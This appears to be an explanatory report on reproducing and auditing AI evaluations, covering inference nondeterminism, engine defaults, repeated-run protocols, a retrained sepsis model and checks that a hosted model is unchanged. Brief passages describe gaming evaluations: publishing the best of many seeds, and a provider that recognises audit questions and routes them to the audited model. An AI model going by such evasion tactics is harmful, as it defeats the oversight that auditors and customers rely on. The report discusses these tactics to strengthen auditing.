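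*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the order in which the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish is not the main cause of differing results. Many engineers had blamed this order, which may change each time, and the post quotes that explanation from Yuan and colleagues. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the result was identical every time.

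The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, does vary. A server with few requests may split a sum of 100 numbers into five parts of 20 to keep its cores busy. With many requests, it may leave the whole sum to one core, and so add the same numbers in a different order. A server that received the same requests together would give the same answers, but users don't control how busy the server is.

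Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. The model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, and d is the difference between their scores, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A small error δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. An error of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points.

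Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used BF16, four types of GPU and batches of 2 to 16 requests, and ran each set-up 50 times. Token probabilities between 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly changed. The variation was about the same size for all the models and GPUs. A model is therefore more likely to change its answer if the answer is long or involves many choices between almost equally likely tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate this risk from the token probabilities of a single run.

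In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverged from that point.

Responses can differ in wording and still be equally correct. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. But when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, one changed word can lead to a different method and a different result.

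### How far scores move between machines

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems. FP32 is the ordinary 32-bit format.

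| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point figure for AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. The text of its answers changed far more than its scores. In BF16, its answers to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

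Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also makes results vary more when a model samples at random, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They had each model answer the 30 AIME problems 16 times in each of six set-ups. Random sampling alone would make a model's average score vary by roughly one to two points, and the observed standard deviations were all below two. With 64 answers per problem, the first model in their table varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37).

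The two studies also seem to disagree about batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Both may be right, since Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared runs on two GPUs with runs on four at each batch size.

### Settings that nobody chose

Larger differences can come from the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five popular engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the model, the prompts, the GPU and the 16-bit format the same, set the temperature to 0, and processed one request at a time. The biggest gap was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions:

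| Engine | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% |
| vLLM | 78.32% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% |
| SGLang | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% |
| Ollama | 61.87% |

Each of the six scores is an average over 12 runs with different seeds (the starting values for random choices), and none varied between runs. Anyone who repeated the Ollama test to check it would have got 61.87% again and might have trusted the result.

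Two hidden defaults caused most of the gap. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, even though Pape and colleagues had chosen an option that should have prevented this. It also penalised repetition, which is a bad default for mathematics because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

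Smaller differences remained after these corrections. Most engines store the results they compute for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, which changes the order of later additions. With Ollama, turning off this reuse raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions. For other engines and models, turning it off often had a negligible effect or lowered the score.

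The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to make it misbehave also varied between engines, by 8.9 points. A company that tests a model with one engine and serves customers with another has therefore not tested the service its customers use.

### The cost of getting identical text

Higher precision is one remedy for rounding differences. According to Yuan and colleagues, running a model in FP32 instead of BF16 doubles both the memory and the time it needs. Their method, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differ between set-ups. Higher precision makes rounding less likely to change a choice between nearly tied options, but the order of the additions can still vary.

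Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The operations were slower, though, and a test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Developers of inference engines soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that took 34% longer on average than the normal mode. In one check of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also works with random sampling, because the same prompt and seed always lead to the same choices.

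vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of another widely used engine, describes a single switch for the same purpose. The feature is still in beta. It used to require vLLM users to have one of two recent series of NVIDIA processors, but it now supports older NVIDIA models and some AMD and Intel hardware too. Its developers have validated it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1.

The slowdown can be much worse on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, because every request then has to use the slower operations. It proposes generating text the fast way and verifying it afterwards. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. Most fast operations already give a request the same result when the batch has the same shape, so *CoRun* pads batches to fixed shapes. *Vosti* (2026) adds that invariant operations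 do not guarantee the same result if the engine's scheduler or cache gives them different inputs.

Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same text on a different type of GPU or after a software update, and people who use a model through a provider's service can't switch batch invariance on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI lets users set a seed and gives them a code that identifies its current set-up, but promises only "mostly consistent" behaviour.

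### Two agents with the same accuracy

When results vary, average accuracy doesn't show how. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same expected accuracy as one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome score, the mean of (2p − 1)² | 0.36 | 1 |
| Chance of eight successes in eight tries at one task | 17% | 80% |
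| Chance of at least one success in eight tries | almost 100% | 80% |

The outcome score is Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, where p is the success rate on one task. Benchmark designers write pass^k for the chance that all k tries succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does.

Both agents have a 20% probability of failure on demand, so a customer who makes one request has no reason to prefer either. But if a program can check the results, agent A succeeds within three tries 99.2% of the time, while retrying doesn't help agent B. If nobody can check the results but the company can find out which tasks agent B fails, it can send those to a person, and agent B will complete the rest without failure.

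The usual estimate of pass^k from c successes in n runs is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The estimate of pass^8 is then 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

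The formula is sound. With ten runs, it can only estimate pass^8 as 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and these estimates average 17% over many sets of ten runs. The formula works well when its estimates are averaged over many tasks, but an estimate from ten runs of one task is very imprecise.

### A protocol for repeated tests

A tester can find out how repeatable a result is with the following steps. The first is largely what Pape and colleagues recommend reporting.

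1. Fix and record the model file, its number format, the complete prompt, the temperature, the seed, any penalties and length limits, the engine with its version and options, and the type and number of GPUs. For a hosted model, record the provider, the exact model name, the date and any code that identifies the set-up.
2. Before each run, restore the databases, files, saved web pages and clock that the agent uses.
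3. Run the whole test at least twice without changing anything, and save every answer. If a language model is the judge, have it grade the same saved answers twice to see how much of the variation is its own.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the seed, the batch size, the GPU or the engine. Finish with live tools in place of saved copies, if the service will use them.

The number of repeats depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose that a test has N independent tasks with m runs each, and that the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. Let V(run) be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Let V(task) be the variance of pᵢ across tasks. The standard error of the average score is then

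√( (V(task) + V(run)/m) / N )

For agent A, V(run) is 0.16 and V(task) is 0. For agent B, V(run) is 0 and V(task) is 0.16. With 100 tasks and one run of each, both have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and you can't tell them apart from a single run of the test. With ten runs of each task, the standard error falls to 1.3 points for agent A but stays at 4 for agent B, because repeating a task that always fails adds no information.

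A tester can make a first estimate of V(run) from two runs per task by halving the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. Agent A's runs would disagree on about 32% of tasks, which gives an estimate of 0.16. With m runs per task, the tester averages c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)) over the tasks, where c is the number of successes on a task. Subtracting V(run)/m from the variance of the tasks' observed success rates gives an estimate of V(task).

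With a fixed number of runs, a tester can best estimate the failure rate on new demands by running as many different tasks as possible once each, provided new tasks take no more effort than repeats. Repeats are useful when the supply of tasks is limited. They are also useful for comparing two versions on the same tasks, where only V(run) matters.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores too often rest on a single run. In its tests, agents attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. The score from a single run of the 500 tasks can have a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces that to at most 0.7.

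To compare two sets of results, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that change from being solved every time to not, or the reverse. Suppose that after an update, an agent begins to solve 12 tasks every time but fails at least once on 3 others it used to solve every time. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The test does not count other changes, such as a rise from one success in five attempts to four, so the study also compares the number of successes on each task.

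A claim that a system always gives the same answer needs many more runs. After five identical answers, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a different one is still 45%. It takes 299 identical answers to bring the bound below 1%, by the same calculation as for tests without a failure.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used repeated runs to study whether agents are becoming more reliable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task, at temperature 0 where users can set it. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

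| Dimension | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same over five runs | Outcomes varied in all models, which chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after the team reworded requests, changed data formats or made tools fail 20% of the time | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse on reworded requests |
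| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious this was | The newest models broke fewer rules |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy improved substantially.

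Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the reason may also be that an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

The outcome score is also biased when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can never split evenly. The expected score from five runs is 0.2 + 0.8S, where S is the true score, so improvements look 20% smaller than they are. This effect is too small to explain the lack of progress on GAIA. Readers of an earlier version found a separate mistake in the paper's description of the calculation.

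Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They say this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching. But even below perfect accuracy, the outcome score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average accuracy, so an agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81. They argue more convincingly that accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, which a company has to know before it can send those tasks to a person.

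Both benchmarks are narrow, and the team used one set of supporting software for each, so other agents built on the same models might behave differently. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) adds results for newer models on multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra solved each task in the "stop" group either every time or never. In the "divert" group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. These failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so making the agents more consistent would not have removed them.

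### Whether a system should be deterministic

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. Customers with identical claims would get different decisions, which is unfair and could create legal problems for the airline. Deterministic output would prevent this and let engineers replay a failure exactly to find its cause.

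A model that always chooses its most probable answer gives the same answer each time, but that answer may still be wrong. If the model would otherwise give the right answer with probability 60% and a single wrong one with probability 40%, this rule removes the failures on that question. If the probabilities are reversed, the model is wrong every time. Every customer who asks the question then gets the wrong answer, and an attacker who finds such a failure can repeat it at will.

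Joshi and colleagues argue against determinism as the normal mode, but accept it for debugging and regression tests. They distinguish three goals, and think most users need a stable distribution of answers and answers with the same meaning rather than the third, identical text. They warn that a test at temperature 0 can miss dangerous answers that a model gives only occasionally. Angell and colleagues' results support this, since far more requests received a harmful answer in repeated random tries than at temperature 0.

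Joshi and colleagues' own experiment is less convincing. They tested 17 models on four language tasks, then reworded the questions and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy at temperature 0 and 85% to 91% with random sampling. But the random sampling figures come from a majority vote over ten answers, while the temperature 0 figures come from a single answer, so the vote may account for much of the difference.

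The paper also treats determinism as if it meant temperature 0. With the seeded sampling that LMSYS describes, a tester can run a model with 1,000 different seeds at the temperature customers will get, see how much its answers vary, and still replay any single failure exactly.

However, seeds give developers a new way to mislead. If a developer runs agent A on 100 tasks with ten different seeds and publishes only the best result, the reported accuracy will be about 86% on average instead of 80%. Anyone who repeats the test with the published seed will get the same inflated result.

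## How an auditor reproduces a developer's results

Repeating a test with the developer's seed can't expose a lucky choice of seed, but using a new seed or new questions might. The problems an audit can reveal therefore depend on which parts of the developer's work the auditor reuses and which they replace.

In the billing example, the company reports 27 serious failures in 1,500 test conversations. An auditor can check this result in four ways:

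| Method | What the auditor needs | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the saved conversations again | The conversations, grades and scoring rules | Wrong counts, grades or formulas | Conversations that came from another version of the model |
| Run the same test again | The model or the service, the test and all settings | Saved results that the model doesn't produce, undocumented settings | A test that is too easy, or that the model saw in training |
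| Test on fresh data | Access to the service, new conversations and an oracle | Results that hold only for the original test | The cause of any difference |
| Train the model again | The training data, the code and enough computing power | Missing steps in the documentation, a lucky training run | Faults peculiar to the model in service |

Scoring the saved conversations again takes little effort and can be enough to overturn a claim. Suppose the auditor reads 300 of the 1,473 conversations that the judge passed and finds two serious failures. At that rate, the judge missed about ten failures in all, so the true count is probably closer to 37 than 27. The two failures found are already enough to overturn the company's claim, since just one more than the original 27 would push the upper bound above 2.5%.

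An auditor testing a system on fresh data needs nothing from the developer except access to the system's outputs. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine* (Schwarz, 2025) cites an outside test of this proprietary model on hospital patients. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

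Retraining takes the most work of these methods. Unlike the others, it tests the developer's training process, because it produces a new network with its own failures. If the new network does worse, the one in service may still be as good as the developer reported. The training process matters most when the developer plans to retrain the model regularly, or when the auditor suspects that the original was one lucky result among many attempts.

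### Closed weights and expensive training

*Auditing AI* distinguishes between access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. An auditor with all four could recreate the system, which developers want to prevent.

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* surveys the usual compromises, such as visits to the developer's premises and access through an API. In each, more access for the auditor means more risk for the owner. An auditor can also send test code to the developer's server and receive only the results. This keeps the weights with the developer, but the auditor has to trust that the server ran the right model.

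An auditor with ordinary customer access can test the system on fresh data, and can rerun the original test if the provider still offers the same version. If the provider also shares the saved answers from that test, the auditor can score them again. Customer access doesn't let the auditor test the model separately from the filters and instructions around it, but this hardly matters for a reliability claim, because customers use the whole service.

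Nobody will retrain a leading language model just to check it, but an auditor with inside access can repeat parts of the process:

- search the training data for the test questions and close copies of them
- take two successive saved states of the model, repeat the training between them, and compare the resulting weights
- train a much smaller model with the same code to find out whether the code and its documentation are complete

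If the saved states match, apart from small rounding differences, that is strong evidence that the stated data and code produced that stretch of training. The comparison doesn't cover the other stretches, so the auditor should choose the stretch at random and not tell the developer in advance.

### The procedure of five public audit offices

Public auditors have written down a procedure that goes as far as retraining. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes guidance that the German audit office wrote with its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. They published it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It is meant for audits of machine learning in public administration, and Schwarz takes three steps from it:

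1. Review the documentation.
2. Inspect the data closely and review the code.
3. Reproduce the training, testing, scoring and performance measures.

The auditor first reviews the developer's documents, which should show what the system is for, what performance it needs and how it was built. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary of the Norwegian audit office's guidance, Beckstrom asks for well-commented code and extensive records of the hardware and software. In the second step, the auditor checks, among other things, whether the developers tested the model on data they had also used to train it, which Beckstrom warns usually inflates the measured performance. The auditor does not run anything until both steps are complete.

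Beckstrom thinks much of this work resembles any other project audit and doesn't necessarily need specialised knowledge of AI. That is plausible for the documents but not for the third step. The UK's National Audit Office expects auditors to understand common programming languages, how developers implement models, and the cloud services that run them.

Many public audits rely on questions rather than on reproducing the developer's results. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* contains the questions that the Norwegian audit office used in its audit of AI in government. The auditors scored each answer 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and added up the scores for each ethical principle. For systems bought from a supplier, they asked whether the supplier had provided documents about the model's performance. A high score shows that an agency manages and documents its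 system well, but two agencies with the same score could have models with very different failure rates.

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by twelve audit offices, used more than 92 questions to compare how prepared governments are for AI. It concludes that commitments to ethical AI often lack "consistent, testable assurance".

### Retraining a sepsis model

Schwarz and three co-authors acted as outside auditors and carried out all three steps on a published model. Moor and colleagues had developed the model in 2023 to predict sepsis in intensive care from hourly measurements and laboratory tests. Their paper was a favourable case for an audit because it had a long supplement, the code was public, and researchers could apply for access to the four patient databases.

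The instructions still didn't work as written. The developers had listed the versions of 119 Python packages but not the version of the R package that prepares the data. The current version produced an error, and the auditors learned which version to use only through an informal conversation. Some file names in the code didn't match the files that earlier steps had created. The code also referred to two types of model that it never defined. The auditors' graphics processor required newer software than the original, so the auditors had to make further changes. A simpler model in the same study, a logistic regression, failed to reach a stable solution on three of the four databases after nearly 14 days of computing.

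The main model was a neural network that uses self-attention, the mechanism behind language models. The auditors searched for good training settings, retrained the network, and tested it on held-out patients from the same database and on patients from the other databases.

| Measure | Published | Retrained | 95% interval for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, same database | 0.846 | 0.797 | 0.789–0.805 |
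| AUC, other databases | 0.761 | 0.717 | 0.693–0.740 |
| Positive predictive value, same database | 42.0% | 39.4% | 33.2–45.7% |
| Positive predictive value, other databases | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.5–32.0% |
| Warning time, other databases | 1.7 hours | No meaningful value | – |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Here, the alarm threshold is set so that the model catches 80% of sepsis cases.

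Schwarz reports that on the other databases, the AUC was 5.83% below the published value and the positive predictive value was 11.03% below. The gaps are larger when measured against guessing. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, so the published model was 0.261 better than guessing and the retrained one 0.217 better, a loss of about 17%. Because 18.8% of the patients in the test had sepsis, random alarms would be right 18.8% of the time, and the retrained model lost about 27% of the published model's advantage over them. Among 1,000 such patients, both models would catch about 150 of the 188 sepsis cases, but the retrained model would raise about 381 false alarms instead of about 323.

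The auditors suspect that the AUC and the positive predictive value fell because they left out two tuning steps that the original study used. They didn't repeat the training with those steps to check. Differences in software or the random search for settings could also have contributed.

Comparing intermediate files helps narrow down where a difference arises. The developers had published the averages and variances they used to put all the measurements on a common scale. The auditors' values differed only from about the tenth decimal place onward, so they had reproduced this part of the data preparation almost exactly, and the main cause of the difference probably lies in a later step.

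The warning time came out as zero for every model and database, and the best clue to the reason also came from intermediate files. For one patient, the auditors' file marked sepsis as present from the first hour. In a file that the developers had sent them privately, the mark began only at the seventh entry. If sepsis is labelled as present from the start, no alarm can come before it, which would explain the zeros. Schwarz therefore suspects an error in the published code, perhaps because the developers had not uploaded their latest version. The auditors had already spent far more time than planned and didn't trace the fault to a particular function.

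The auditors never ran the developers' original trained network. If they had tested it on the same patients and got an AUC of 0.761, they would have known that the published score was right and the problem lay in the training. A score of 0.717 would have suggested that the problem lay in the evaluation. An auditor who has a choice should therefore start with the saved outputs, then run the original network, and retrain last.

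Schwarz also checked whether two auditors would judge the project's documents alike. Each independently answered the same 30 questions, rating them as not addressed, partly addressed or fully addressed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.51. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

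κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The published ratings imply that the auditors agreed on 18 questions, differed by one step on nine, and gave opposite ratings on three. One of the three was whether the developers had agreed the model's assumptions with the people affected. The first auditor accepted informal evidence, while the second wanted a formal process. Schwarz follows a common convention in calling the kappa of 0.51 "fair to good", but a developer might reasonably object if a certificate depended on who did the audit. The kappa measures only agreement on the questionnaire, not whether the retrained model matched the original.

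### When two results agree

Schwarz concludes that the audit reproduced the "magnitude" of the published results. Whether that is good enough depends on how large a gap is acceptable, and the auditors hadn't set a margin in advance. Without one, an auditor can judge almost any gap acceptable or unacceptable.

Some gap is normal. If a developer and an auditor each test a model on their own random sample of 500 questions, and its true accuracy is 85%, then in 95% of cases the two scores will differ by no more than

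1.96 · √(2 · 0.85 · 0.15 / 500) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

A gap of 3 points is therefore evidence of neither a mistake nor agreement. With only 50 questions each, chance alone could produce a gap of 14 points, so an auditor who counts every non-significant difference as a successful reproduction could approve almost any result by testing very little. In the sepsis audit, for example, the interval for the positive predictive value on the other databases just includes the published 31.8%, but it also includes 24.5%, which would mean many more false alarms.

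To show agreement, the auditor first chooses the largest acceptable difference, say 3 points, and then calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the two scores. The results agree if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. (A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side, and only one side matters when the true difference is outside the margin.) Two samples of 500 questions can't pass this test, because the interval extends 3.7 points either way even when the scores are identical. Each sample needs about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of passing when the accuracy hasn't changed.

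If both runs use the same questions, the auditor can compare the results question by question and needs far fewer questions. Suppose a rerun of 500 questions gets 12 wrong that the developer's run got right, and 8 right that the developer's run got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 0.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 2.3 to a rise of 0.7. This interval is well within the margin because the other 480 questions had the same result in both runs and add almost no uncertainty.

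The comparison can also reveal a problem even when the totals match. Both runs might score 85% with 75 wrong answers, even though 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. If the system is set up to give identical output each time, these 40 changes mean that something differs between the runs, such as the model version or a hidden setting. If the system picks tokens at random, the auditor should compare the 40 changes with the number of changes between two of the developer's own runs.

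The right margin depends on the decision the result has to support. A hospital might tolerate a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of correct alarms if staff could still respond to them all. The billing company's claim allows no margin, because one extra failure changes the conclusion. In that case it makes sense to run a larger test, since arguing about whether 27 and 29 agree won't settle anything.

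Gundersen's *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* distinguishes three degrees of success. A study is "outcome reproducible" if the new run gives identical outputs. It is "analysis reproducible" if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and "inferentially reproducible" if a different analysis leads to that conclusion. If the auditor used the same code and data, identical outputs show only that the result doesn't depend on the computer. Gundersen puts more trust in a conclusion that still holds with new code and new data.

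Each degree applies to a single conclusion, so one audit can have mixed results. In the sepsis audit, the self-attention network again ranked first, ahead of a different neural network and a model built from decision trees. That ranking is analysis reproducible. The claim that the network gives 1.7 hours' warning on patients from other databases isn't reproducible to any degree from the published code.

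### Errors that reproduce perfectly

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test also appeared in the model's training data. The model answers all 200 correctly, along with 80% of the others, so it scores 84%. Everyone who reruns the test will get 84%, but the model will answer only 80% of users' new questions correctly. This problem is called leakage, because information that the model won't have in real use has leaked into its training or its test.

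Leakage is common in published research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) collects reports of it from 17 fields, affecting about 300 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies of civil war in which complex models seemed to predict far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage.

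TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has found leakage in commercial systems too. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists typical findings from its audits. Some developers had put images from one video into both the training and the test data. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network could recognise scenes from its training data. Others had selected input features or rescaled the data before splitting off the test set, so the test data had influenced the model.

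Some leakage doesn't involve shared examples. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model would be accurate on any set of records but useless for finding undiagnosed people.

The sepsis model may have a related weakness. To test its robustness, Schwarz's team added random noise to 59 clinical measurements, with the same standard deviation as the measurements themselves. The AUC on patients from other databases was 0.799 with the noise and 0.788 without it. Schwarz takes this as a sign of resilience, but a model that relied on blood pressure and laboratory values would probably perform worse when they became so unreliable. The noise left 131 other inputs unchanged, and 118 of these record whether and how often staff took each measurement. The model may therefore have learned mainly from doctors' decisions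 to order tests, which they tend to do when they are already worried. The audit didn't test this explanation, and the comparison covers only 118 hospital stays, so the result is only a reason to investigate further.

Rerunning a test also repeats any errors in the labels. If the billing company's answer key contains an outdated refund limit, the same correct answers will count as failures every time. In the sepsis data, the labels depend on a score for organ failure. When the records lacked the information for one organ, the developers set that part of the score to zero, as though the organ were healthy. Some patients with sepsis may therefore be labeled as not having it, and an auditor who uses the same rule will reproduce those mistakes.

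*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) notes that a result can be strictly reproducible but meaningless. In research on networks that measure how similar two images are, for example, several papers credited their progress to a new training method when they had also changed other parts of the network. Rerunning the code would have confirmed the scores without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

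An auditor can find such errors only by reading the data and code or by testing on fresh data. In the leaked-questions example, scoring the 200 and the 800 questions separately would show the gap. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the code even without time to retrain the model. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil war studies only because the studies' data and code were available.

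### Whether the service still runs the audited model

An auditor who has the weights as a file can identify them with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the code. The auditor records the hash in the report, and anyone with the file can later check that it matches.

Customers of a hosted service don't have the model file, and a provider could publish the right hash while running another model. Some processors can sign a statement of which program and files they have loaded, so customers don't have to rely on the provider's claim. They still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and few services offer these statements for large models.

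An auditor who has only the model's answers can use them to check whether the model has changed since the audit. During the audit, the auditor asks a fixed set of questions many times and stores the answers, then repeats the questions later. If the service is deterministic, any difference in the text is a sign that the model may have changed. If it picks tokens at random, the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the model is asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, and it chooses 7 in 60% of 200 attempts during the audit and in 40% of 200 attempts a month later. If the model had not changed, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such checks.

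*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a test of this kind that compares whole texts, and applies it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven of the services produced a different distribution of answers than the reference weights did.

Such a difference doesn't prove that a service has become less reliable. The provider may have compressed the model to save memory, for example, with little effect on its failure rate. Either way, someone has to test the new version.

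Regular checks need a strict threshold. An auditor who checks every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At 0.1% per check, the chance falls to about 5%. The questions must also stay secret and resemble ordinary requests. Otherwise a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the old model, while customers get the new one.

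Passing the check isn't complete proof either, because a small update might change how the model handles foreign-currency disputes without affecting its answers to any of the stored questions. It is therefore sensible to include among those questions some of the demands that matter most for the reliability claim.

### What rules and audit schemes require

The rules differ in how much reproduction they demand, and partly in what they mean by the word. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the basis for the 2020 assessment list. The guidelines define a system as reproducible if an experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. This report calls that repeatability, and a test with leaked questions would satisfy it. The guidelines also require auditability, which "enables the assessment of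 algorithms, data and design processes" (quoted in *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

The EU's binding AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or medical diagnosis, to keep technical documentation and automatic logs. As Verma and colleagues explain, independent organisations called notified bodies assess some of these systems before they go on sale. A notified body can access the training and test data if it needs them for its assessment. If the provider's tests aren't convincing, the body must run its own. It can also ask for the trained model, including the parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. For many other high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system.

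These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives their developers a way to show that they comply. Under the code, safety evaluations of models that could pose large-scale risks should be reproducible. Developers can support this by having outsiders repeat the evaluations, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office the test data, evaluation code and details of the set-up. These models should also undergo independent external evaluations, with exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code mainly covers severe risks, such as help with biological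 weapons, so a developer could follow it fully without measuring how often a model gives customers wrong billing advice.

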